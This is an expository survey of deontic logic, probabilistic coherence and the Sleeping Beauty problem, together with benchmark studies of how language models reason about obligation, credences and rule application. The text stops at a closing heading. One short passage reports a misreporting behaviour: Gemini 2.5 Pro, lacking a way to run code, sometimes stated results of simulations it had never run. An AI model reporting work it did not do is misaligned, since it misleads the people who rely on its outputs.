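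Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that express negation differently but that Hasan and colleagues regard as identical in meaning. They point out that a question beginning "is it not probable that" can sound like an invitation to agree, so some answers marked wrong may come from reasonable readings of an odd question.

Their answer key also has a debatable entry. It lists as valid the step from "probably, if A then B" to "B is at least as likely as A". Suppose someone is certain to toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Probably, if the coin is tossed, it lands heads, but heads (0.6) is less likely than the toss (1). The step is safe only when the conditional is certain, so a model that rejected it as stated would be right.

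### Standard deontic logic

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation and permission, and its modern form goes back to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Logicians write OA for "it is obligatory that A" and PA for "it is permissible that A". Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds four principles to ordinary logic:

- Duality: PA means the same as "not O(not A)". You may do something exactly when you have no obligation to refrain from it.
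- Distribution: O(if A then B) and OA together give OB.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem of logic, so is OA.
- The axiom that OA gives PA: whatever you must do, you may do.

Distribution and necessitation together imply that you ought to do whatever follows logically from what you ought to do. This rule causes much of the trouble below. To derive it, suppose A logically entails B. Then "if A then B" is a theorem, so O(if A then B) is also a theorem by necessitation, and OA implies OB by distribution.

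We can interpret these principles using ideal worlds, which are the possible worlds where everyone meets every requirement. OA is true if A holds in every ideal world, and PA is true if A holds in at least one. The axiom that OA implies PA then amounts to the claim that there is at least one ideal world. It also excludes conflicts of duty, because if OA is true then so is PA, which by duality means that O(not A) is false.

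### Ross's paradox and free choice

Alf Ross published the first paradox in 1941, and it needs only three lines:

1. You ought to post the letter: O(post).
2. "You post the letter" logically entails "you post the letter or burn it".
3. So you ought to post the letter or burn it: O(post or burn).

The conclusion sounds absurd because it seems to imply that you could do your duty by burning the letter. Defenders of SDL reply that the conclusion is true but unhelpful. You post the letter in every ideal world, so you post it or burn it in every ideal world, and burning it still violates the obligation in line 1. On this view, line 3 sounds wrong because people who say "you must do this or that" usually mean to offer a choice.

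That impression of choice is behind the second paradox, which Hans Kamp discussed in 1973. "You may eat an apple or a banana" seems to tell you that you may eat an apple. SDL does not support this step, because there might be ideal worlds with a banana but none with an apple. Suppose one therefore adds a rule that P(A or B) gives PA and also PB. Then:

1. You may eat an apple: P(apple).
2. Any ideal world where you eat an apple is one where you eat an apple or burn down the house. So P(apple or arson).
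3. By the new rule, you may burn down the house: P(arson).

Nothing here depends on arson, so a single permission permits everything. Since obligations give permissions, a single obligation would do so too.

One way out is to give up line 2 and deny that permission to do A gives permission to do "A or B". Another is to keep SDL and treat the free choice as something speakers convey, though it doesn't follow logically. A third is to hold that "or" works differently after "may". "Might" raises a similar dispute. Holliday and colleagues found that many models inferred "John might clean his room and John might go to the lecture" from "John might clean his room or go to the lecture", but not from "John might clean his room or he might go to the lecture". Some specialists in semantics defend this combination. But most of the models also accepted that the two starting sentences are equivalent, and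 equivalent sentences can hardly have different consequences.

### Chisholm's paradox

The third paradox, from Roderick Chisholm in 1963, concerns what one ought to do after failing to do what one ought. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has a version about a manager. With the fact of her failure added, it comes to four sentences:

1. The manager ought to review the budget: O(review).
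2. It ought to be that if she reviews it, she submits it for approval: O(if review then submit).
3. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it: if not review, then O(not submit).
4. She does not review it: not review.

Lines 1 and 2 give O(submit) by distribution, and lines 3 and 4 give O(not submit) by modus ponens. But O(submit) implies P(submit), so O(not submit) is false by duality. SDL therefore yields a contradiction from four sentences that could easily all be true in an ordinary office.

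Lines 2 and 3 are similar in English but have different forms in the logic. Giving them the same form doesn't help, because one of them then follows from another line, whereas in English neither follows from any of the others. If line 2 becomes "if review, then O(submit)", it follows from line 4 alone, because a material conditional with a false first part is true. If line 3 becomes "O(if not review then not submit)", it follows from line 1 alone, because she reviews the budget in every ideal world.

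James Forrester's "gentle murder" combines this problem with the rule behind Ross's paradox. One ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to kill gently. Someone who kills therefore ought to kill gently. Killing gently entails killing, so by that rule he ought to kill, which contradicts the first obligation.

Logicians have been repairing SDL for about sixty years. One approach attaches times to obligations, so that the manager ought to review and submit the budget up to the deadline, but ought not to submit it once she has missed the deadline. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that this cannot solve every version of the problem, because sometimes the obligations all hold at the same time. In one example, there ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. The paper instead treats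 norms as constraints that other norms can override.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses default rules, which yield an obligation only if that obligation is consistent with the facts. Once it is a fact that the manager has not reviewed the budget, the rules no longer produce the duty to submit the budget. Any solution of this kind must still allow us to say that she did wrong.

Another family of systems has a basic operator for conditional obligation, "given A, it ought to be that B", that cannot be defined using O and the material conditional. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed such a logic in 1997, and the literature listed in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) shows how hard it is to get one right. In 2017 Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported a conflict between some of the system's conditions, and in 2022 Carmo and Jones published a revised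 version. Kjos-Hanssen has also formalized work on deontic logic in the proof assistant Lean. A proof assistant can confirm what follows in each of these systems, but choosing between them, as with any formal models, requires other grounds.

### A test whose key departs from SDL

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of these patterns. It uses 640 problems about obligation and permission, drawn from 11 patterns, and 480 about knowledge and possibility, drawn from 8. Each problem asks whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "you are permitted not to attend the meeting" follows from "you are not required to attend the meeting". Ozeki and colleagues tested five models, none of which is a reasoning model in the current sense: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4.

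GPT-4o did best on the normative problems. The results, in per cent:

| GPT-4o | No examples | With examples | Prompted to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation and permission | 84.22 | 97.03 | 85.31 |
| Knowledge and possibility | 93.75 | 92.29 | 91.67 |

The content of the sentences strongly affected accuracy, as it does in ordinary syllogisms. On the normative problems, when given no examples, GPT-4o was right 94 per cent of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense, 87 per cent when they contained nonsense words, and 72 per cent when they went against common sense. Phi-4 did better on the problems that went against common sense (88 per cent) than on those that agreed with it (76 per cent).

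These percentages measure agreement with an answer key that differs from SDL. Ozeki and colleagues explain both paradoxes and then side with ordinary intuition. In their key, Ross's inference and the step from "you may do A" to "you may do A or B" are invalid, although both are valid in SDL. The free-choice step from "you may do A or B" to "you may do A" is valid in their key but not in SDL. This position is defensible, and it avoids the collapse described above because it blocks the second line of that derivation, but it is still disputed.

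The choice affects the three patterns, which make up 160 of the 640 problems, so someone who applied SDL perfectly would score 75 per cent, lower than four of the five models.

It also changes what the rise from 84 to 97 per cent means. The prompt with examples contained one solved problem for each pattern, including Ross's letter with the answer "non-entailment". With the examples, GPT-4o's agreement with the key on the Ross problems rose from 40 to 100 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 10 to 100 per cent. Of the 82 additional problems that GPT-4o got right with the examples, 56 belonged to the three patterns on which the key departs from SDL, so most of the improvement came from learning which answers the key gives. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that superficial pattern matching may explain the gains.

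### "You must" and "you can choose to"

The models' most surprising failure was on the step from obligation to permission, which is an axiom of SDL and valid according to the answer key. GPT-4o accepted this step in only 57 per cent of the problems when given no examples, and in 82 per cent when given some. Yet it always accepted the equivalent step from "you may not" to "it's not the case that you must". Ozeki and colleagues treat this difference as a logical inconsistency.

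In one of the scored errors, GPT-4o had to determine whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". It answered no, explaining that the first sentence makes taking care of your health a requirement and the second makes it a matter of choice.

That is a good answer, because in ordinary English "you can choose to do A" normally suggests that you can also choose not to. Philosophers call such an act *optional*, and SDL expresses this with two formulas, PA and P(not A). The second is equivalent to "not OA". So if "can choose to" means "optional", the sentence contradicts "you must" rather than following from it. In a similar item, the premise was "You must follow the rules of the game" and the conclusion was "You can choose to follow the rules of the game". All five models rejected the inference, even with examples in the prompt, and all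 five were marked wrong.

The wording probably explains only some of the failures. Ozeki and colleagues used five expressions for permission: "permissible", "acceptable", "permitted", "allowed" and "can choose to". If each appeared equally often, "can choose to" would occur in about a fifth of the problems. It could account for nearly all of the 18 per cent that GPT-4o got wrong when given examples, but for less than half of the 43 per cent it got wrong without them. Even "you are allowed to" can suggest that the act is optional, though less strongly. Researchers would have to score each expression separately, or tell the models that "permitted" means only "not forbidden", to distinguish bad logic from a reasonable reading of the English.

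### Applying written rules

Published tests of newer models have moved from the principles of deontic logic to the application of written rules. In law and company policy, an answer key can be based on a text that everyone accepts as binding, so the dispute over SDL matters less. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Most of them (5,314) are yes-or-no questions about housing law. In a tax computation, the model gets the statute and the facts about a taxpayer and must calculate the tax owed. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and the program then derived the answer.

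On subsets chosen for their difficulty, the best score for computing tax was 44.4 per cent, by the reasoning model o3. On housing law, the best score was just under 47 out of 100 on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally. Small changes of method had large effects. On baggage fees, o3 scored 90.8 per cent with worked examples of the translation in the prompt and 18.5 per cent without them. Because the hard subsets are small (35 cases for the tax computation) and difficult by design, these figures do not show how often a model would go wrong on an ordinary case.

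Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every attempt to write a correct program. In housing law, 94 to 97 per cent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax computation, the models most often encoded the facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status, and with baggage fees they most often made arithmetic errors. As with the deductive puzzles, the errors were in what the models gave the solver.

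Better access to the text helped some models a good deal. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) stored the statute as a file that the model could search with ordinary computer tools. In the best version of this set-up, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax computations rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and the score of the large open model Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53 to 77. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 34 to 11, though some of the open models' failures were due to a ten-minute time limit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what they can do.

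Even here, the answer key for the immigration tasks comes from what the appeals office decided in the real cases, not from proof. The key counts an appeal sent back for further work as accepted. When a model disagrees with the office, either may be wrong.

### From correct inference to knowing what one ought to do

In deontic logic, a conclusion contains an obligation only if the premises do, except in trivial cases such as the obligation that it either rain or not rain. Someone therefore has to recognize the first obligation without using the logic.

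Ozeki and colleagues give "It is not obligatory to care for your children" as one example of a sentence that goes against common sense. In SDL and in their answer key, it follows that you may neglect to care for them. A model gets the point for accepting this inference, whether or not it can recognize that the premise is morally wrong, and loses the point if it rejects the conclusion on moral grounds. Such rejections might account for some of GPT-4o's lower score on these problems.

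Recognizing an obligation is a separate skill, and one study suggests that models rely heavily on words such as "must" and "ought to" to do it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models everyday sentences that express no real duty and asked whether each expressed an obligation. GPT-4o said yes to 2 per cent of the sentences, and to 98 per cent when such words were added. It also missed real duties, recognizing only 6 per cent of a collection of sentences about moral obligations without these words and 99 per cent with them. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 with the added words, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

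The wording of the question may again partly explain the effect. A sentence such as "you must take an umbrella" is deontic in the grammarian's sense, even if nobody has a duty to carry one. Park and colleagues anticipated this and also asked whether the sentence was an obligation and whether it demanded compliance in all cases. The effect persisted, which makes a mere misunderstanding of "deontic" less likely. Prompts that combined solved examples with moral reasoning reduced the effect.

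Logic can also expose conflicts between a model's moral answers, but only after someone has translated them into formulas. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses the obligation operator O to compare answers to different prompts about the same scenario. In one pair, the first answer makes respect for the right to the truth an unconditional obligation, while the second makes truth-telling only possibly obligatory, and only under certain conditions. The paper explicitly assumes that two differently named formulas stand for the same duty. If they don't, the answers may be compatible.

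Deontic logic can show that a person cannot fulfil both of two duties, but not which one she should fulfil. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes 156 dilemmas taken from classic books. For each one, a solver confirmed that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. In standard deontic logic (SDL), the two duties contradict each other, because together they imply an obligation, and so a permission, to do the impossible. Anyone reasoning in SDL must therefore deny that one of them is a duty. A weaker logic, without the axiom that OA implies PA (whatever is obligatory is permitted), allows both duties, and the person does wrong whatever she does. Neither logic contains a reason for fulfilling one duty rather than the other. The training set built from these dilemmas pairs each one with five ethical frameworks, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics, and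 the solver's result is the same under all five.

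## Coherent degrees of belief

Logic can show that two duties conflict without showing which one to give up. Similarly, probability theory can show that someone's degrees of belief are inconsistent without showing which one to change. Philosophers have no established answer to whether free will is compatible with determinism, so nobody can mark a credence of 0.7 in that claim right or wrong. But someone who has a credence of 0.7 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation has made a mistake, whatever the truth about free will, because the two numbers should add up to 1.

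This is a mistake only if credences should obey the rules of probability. The two main arguments for this requirement work by showing that incoherent credences are worse than they need to be, however the world turns out.

### The betting argument

The betting argument is the Dutch Book argument again. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. The pair costs her 1.20 and returns 1 whether or not A is true. If her credences are too low, say 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 0.80, and she has to pay out 1.

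With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, no combination of bets guarantees a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) builds on the general result, which Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. For any finite collection of claims, a person's credences allow a guaranteed loss if and only if no probability distribution fits them. The "only if" matters because the argument would be worthless if coherent credences also allowed a guaranteed loss.

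Critics who doubt that losing money is the right sort of reason to change one's beliefs can add that she could avoid the loss without changing hers. Once she owns the first ticket, she can see that buying the second would guarantee a loss, and refuse it.

Defenders reply that the bets only reveal an existing inconsistency, an idea that dates to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Judging the tickets one at a time, she values them at 1.20 in total. But she knows that the pair pays exactly 1, so she also values the pair at 1. She has put two prices on the same thing, which is a fault even if she never gambles. Critics answer that this reasoning works only if two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. That seems reasonable for small amounts of money, but it is close to the rule for adding probabilities, which the argument was meant to establish.

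### The accuracy argument

The second argument is based on how far credences are from the truth, rather than on money. The ideal credence in a claim is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. To find the squared error, we square each credence's distance from the ideal and add up the results. If A is true, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same.

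| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore do better than 0.6 and 0.6 in both cases. We can see why this works in general by plotting the two credences as a point on a graph. The truth is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between them. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to both ends. Moving along the line reduces the distance to one end but increases the distance to the other. So for every incoherent pair there is a coherent pair that is more accurate in both cases, while no pair is more accurate than a coherent pair in both cases. James Joyce developed this into an argument about rational belief in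 1998.

The main objection is that the result depends on how one measures error. If errors are not squared, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether the claim is true or false, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. With three possibilities, of which exactly one is true, incoherent credences can even have less error than coherent ones. Credences of 0 in each are incoherent and have a total error of 1, compared with 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 for the coherent credences of 1/3 in each.

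The reply is that unsquared error is a bad measure because exaggerating one's confidence can lower one's expected error. Someone who is 60 per cent confident of A expects an error of 0.48 from a credence of 0.6, but only 0.40 from a credence of 1. By this measure she should become certain of A without any new evidence. Under squared error, she expects her own credence of 0.6 to have the lowest error. The accuracy result holds for a wide class of measures with this property. A critic can still ask why a good measure must let every *coherent* believer expect her own credences to be the most accurate, since this requirement favours coherent credences from the start.

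Neither argument establishes which coherent credences an incoherent person should adopt. As the table shows, someone with a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A can become coherent by lowering the second to 0.4, but this makes her less accurate if A is false.

### Testing consistency on conceptual questions

The benchmark ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), by Cooper and colleagues, tests how coherently language models answer questions without known answers. Separate instances of the same model answer related questions, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Some items ask for probabilities, such as those of A and of "A and B", and others ask the model to rank options by preference. Preferences can also conflict, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

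ACCoRD has almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types. Language models wrote them and an automated process screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand. Hand-checking matters because a constraint is valid only if the logical relation it assumes holds. If it treats one question as the negation of another when it is not quite that, a consistent model will appear to contradict itself.

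Only the 567 approved constraints count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines ACCoRD with two other benchmarks. A score of 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency. In August 2026, even the highest-scoring models were well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would approach it. They think that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, that is good evidence that its reasoning about those questions can't be trusted by default.

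The test is much harder when each question goes to a separate instance of the model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put together 30 scenarios, each a set of related questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of 95 per cent or higher. Each scenario tested one of three rules: that descriptions of the same event get the same probability, that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, and that an event is never more probable than one it implies. When three models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 per cent of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

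Models that do this well in a single chat can evidently apply the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues suggest that answers are inconsistent between chats because they don't all draw on one lasting representation. This failing is less basic than not understanding probability, but it affects anyone who asks a model a single question, since another chat might have given a conflicting answer.

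### Forecasts and calculations

Studies of other kinds of question can compare coherence with accuracy, because the answers are known or become known. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events that one can build from these ranges. They then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

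In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes a sure profit of about 0.011.

The average guaranteed profit was about 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, which is about what one could make from someone with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.7 in not-A. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95 per cent of its answers were the same on all five attempts. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its answers less coherent. When it answered all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, as it did for the better models in the single chats of Filbry and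 colleagues.

The most recent models do well when they can calculate the answer. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in the possible cases, weighted by the probability of each case. One item is about whether an invented textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. From the information supplied, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. So the overall probability of closure should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each model had to give each of these probabilities in a separate call.

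On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the answer implied by its other probabilities by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap about 4.5 times as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's, measured in log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Longer written reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The comparison used only 95 items. All seven models were close to perfect on the simpler items that stated every probability. The gaps were largest when the evidence was given in words such as "usually" and the event combined several claims.

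If a model calculates every answer correctly, its answers will be coherent, because correct answers are consistent with one another. Measuring coherence on questions that can be calculated therefore adds little to measuring accuracy. The questions in ACCoRD can't be answered by calculation, so a model's answers to them will be coherent only if its opinions are.

Older models were much less coherent. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. It counted a failure when the forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from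 forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 per cent of the checks that compared a claim with its negation.

### Changing one's mind coherently

Coherence also concerns how credences change. If someone's present credence differs from the average credence she expects to have after seeing some evidence, a bettor can offer her a series of bets that together are certain to lose her money, even though she considers each one fair when it is offered. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest guaranteed loss from such bets, as a share of her wealth. For a yes-or-no question on which the two credences differ by D, this share is D / (1 + D), so a difference of 0.1 could cost her about 9 per cent.

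Filbry and colleagues tested whether models revise their credences by conditionalization. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the models how probable each result was for each class. After each experiment, the models had to give the new probability of each class. Even recent open models gave answers far from the correct probabilities unless they reasoned in writing, which brought their answers close to exact and left mostly arithmetic mistakes.

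In a harder version, the correct answer required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. Conditionalization is another step that models can now do well, provided that someone has already specified the hypotheses and probabilities.

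### Whether the stated number is the credence

These tests treat the numbers a model writes as its credences. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked models for both a confidence score and fair betting odds on their answers to questions about causation. GPT-4 Turbo gave a confidence of at least 95 out of 100 for 78 per cent of its answers, but it never offered odds better than even. The betting argument assumes that credences fix betting prices, so this mismatch is a reason to doubt that the numbers are credences. However, the model may have misunderstood the word "odds", which the three models in the study used in different ways.

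In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared what models stated with the probabilities they assigned to the next word. Models that correctly stated that each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6 still strongly favoured "1" when completing a sentence about how the die landed. Andrews and Sarkar accordingly treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense. Coherence matters to someone who relies on the responses whether or not they correspond to such beliefs.

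### From coherence to good judgment

A person's credences can be coherent and still all be far from the truth. If A is false, coherent credences of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in not-A have a squared error of 1.62, about three times that of incoherent credences of 0.6 in each. Likewise, one philosopher can have a credence of 0.95 that free will is compatible with determinism and another a credence of 0.05. Both can be coherent, though one of them is badly wrong.

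The evidence still links coherence with accuracy in practice. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of those models may have seen the share prices in training, which would distort their accuracy scores. In Potash's study, each model's direct answers had two to five times as much error when they clearly conflicted with its other answers as when they agreed with them. Part of this is unavoidable, since two very different estimates of the same probability cannot both be close to the truth. The conflict also does not show which estimate to trust. When the direct and indirect estimates clearly disagreed, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

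The link between consistency and accuracy also depends on which rule one tests. Paleka and colleagues found that consistency about conditional probabilities (P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)) had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For consistency between a claim and its negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did nothing to improve accuracy.

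They also wrote a program to make forecasts more consistent by asking GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusting its answers until they fitted together. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A model could pass some of the checks by answering 50 per cent to every question. For example, its probabilities for a claim and its negation would always add up to 1. It would fail the check on conditional probabilities, because the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A would be 0.25, while its answer for A and B together would be 0.5.

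This matters because developers could train models for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar propose using the bettor's guaranteed profit as a training signal, which has the advantage of not requiring known answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model might learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better, and its score would then no longer be good evidence of accuracy. They also expect that it would be hard for a model to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But a consistent picture can be false, and a model trained only on the agreement between its answers would learn nothing new about share prices or free will. The correlations with accuracy come from questions with known answers, about share prices, news events and invented textile plants, and no one can calculate such a correlation for the questions in ACCoRD.

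## The Sleeping Beauty problem

Two people with coherent credences can still disagree about whether a fair coin landed heads. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which concerns *self-locating credences*, or degrees of belief about who, where or when one is. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) started the philosophical debate, though game theorists had published a version of the problem three years earlier.

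On Sunday, researchers explain the whole experiment to Beauty, who is perfectly rational, and put her to sleep. They then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only; if it lands tails, on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so a Tuesday awakening feels exactly like a Monday one. When she wakes on Monday, before anyone tells her the day, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

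*Halfers* answer 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so waking up gives her no reason to change her mind. *Thirders* answer 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the awakenings would follow heads, and she can't tell which kind of awakening this is. Ackermans (*Sleeping Beauty*, 2024) believes that thirders are in the majority but sees no consensus in sight.

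### Deriving 1/3

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), and tails and Tuesday (T2). Her credences in them must add up to 1. The coin landed heads only in H1, so the question is what credence she should have in H1.

Elga first supposes that Beauty learns the coin landed tails. She is then in either T1 or T2, which feel the same to her and differ only in the day. She has no reason to favour either, so she should give them equal credence.

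Suppose instead that she learns it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night, and Elga argues that the timing of the toss should make no difference to her credence. She would then be predicting the result of a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. By conditionalization, her credences in H1 and T1 must have been equal before she learned the day. All three credences are equal, so each is 1/3.

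This answer has the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although nothing she learns rules out any way the experiment could go. She also knows on Sunday that it will fall. Elga accepts this and rejects Reflection, a principle Bas van Fraassen had defended. Reflection implies that if you are certain you will have a particular credence tomorrow, without learning anything new or suffering any mental mishap, you should have that credence today.

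Elga explains that the day becomes relevant to the coin once Beauty is unsure what day it is. If it is Monday, heads has probability 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, heads is impossible. Her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so her credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

Ackermans reaches the same number by adding a dream to the experiment. In this version, Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the researchers wake her or leave her asleep. While dreaming, she knows how the experiment works but not what day it is. There are four possibilities, heads or tails on Monday or Tuesday, and she gives each a credence of 1/4. When the researchers wake her in the afternoon, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday". The other three credences rise to 1/3 each.

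The last step is conditionalization, which does not always work for self-locating beliefs. Someone who knows at 12:00 that it is 12:00 has a credence of 0 in "it is 12:05". Conditionalization only rescales credences, so it cannot raise that 0 to 1 five minutes later. Ackermans replies that this problem arises only when the claim's truth value changes in the meantime. The truth value of "today is Monday" does not change between morning and afternoon, so Beauty can conditionalize as usual.

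Halfers could dispute the dreamer's four equal credences or her updating, and Ackermans defends both. The comparison with the original problem may be easier to dispute. Without the dream, Beauty is never conscious on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so she never considers four possibilities and then rules one out by waking up. Ackermans holds that the two cases are still analogous.

### Two ways of answering 1/2

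David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. He held that only new evidence should change Beauty's credence and that waking up gives her none, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. He agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 deserve equal credences, which makes them 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2 and scales up the rest, which raises her credence in heads to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

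But if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this, arguing that learning it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, so her credence can differ from the known chance of heads.

*Double halfers* find that incredible and say that her credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. But conditionalization does not allow this. Since heads is possible only on Monday, the rule requires her new credence in heads to be 1/2 divided by her earlier credence that it was Monday. The result is 1/2 only if she was already certain that it was Monday, and she was not. Double halfers therefore have to say that conditionalization, at least in its usual form, does not apply when someone learns where she is in time. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom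 (2007) defends a "hybrid" model with these credences. He acknowledges that it appears to violate conditionalization, but argues that there is no conflict once we look more closely at how the rule works with self-locating information.

| Position | Heads, on waking | Monday, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
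| Double halfer (usual version) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Double halfers need another rule for changing credences. One candidate is the Halfer Rule, under which Beauty should change her beliefs about the world only in response to what her evidence shows about the world, not what it shows about her place in it. She wakes on Monday however the coin lands, so learning that it is Monday should not affect her credence in heads.

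Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues that this rule gives unacceptable results in another case. Suppose that the researchers wake Beauty on both days, again with the drug in between. They toss a separate fair coin for each day and show her that day's result. She wakes and sees heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should be 1/2, because the other coin is fair and independent of this one. But all she has learned about the world is that at least one coin landed heads. That leaves three equally likely results (both heads, heads then tails, tails then heads), and the coins match in only one of them, so the Halfer Rule gives 1/3. It would also give 1/3 if she saw tails, so she would know before looking that her credence was about to fall from 1/2 to 1/3. A double halfer can avoid this by adopting another rule, but then has to say what it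 is.

An extreme version of the problem makes it easier to see why double halfing is attractive. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty a million times if the coin lands tails. A thirder must then say that she should be almost certain of tails just because she is awake, with a credence of only 1/1,000,001 in heads. On Lewis's view, once she learns that it is the first day, she should have a credence of 0.999999 that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. Double halfers say her credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns what day it is.

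### Betting on the coin

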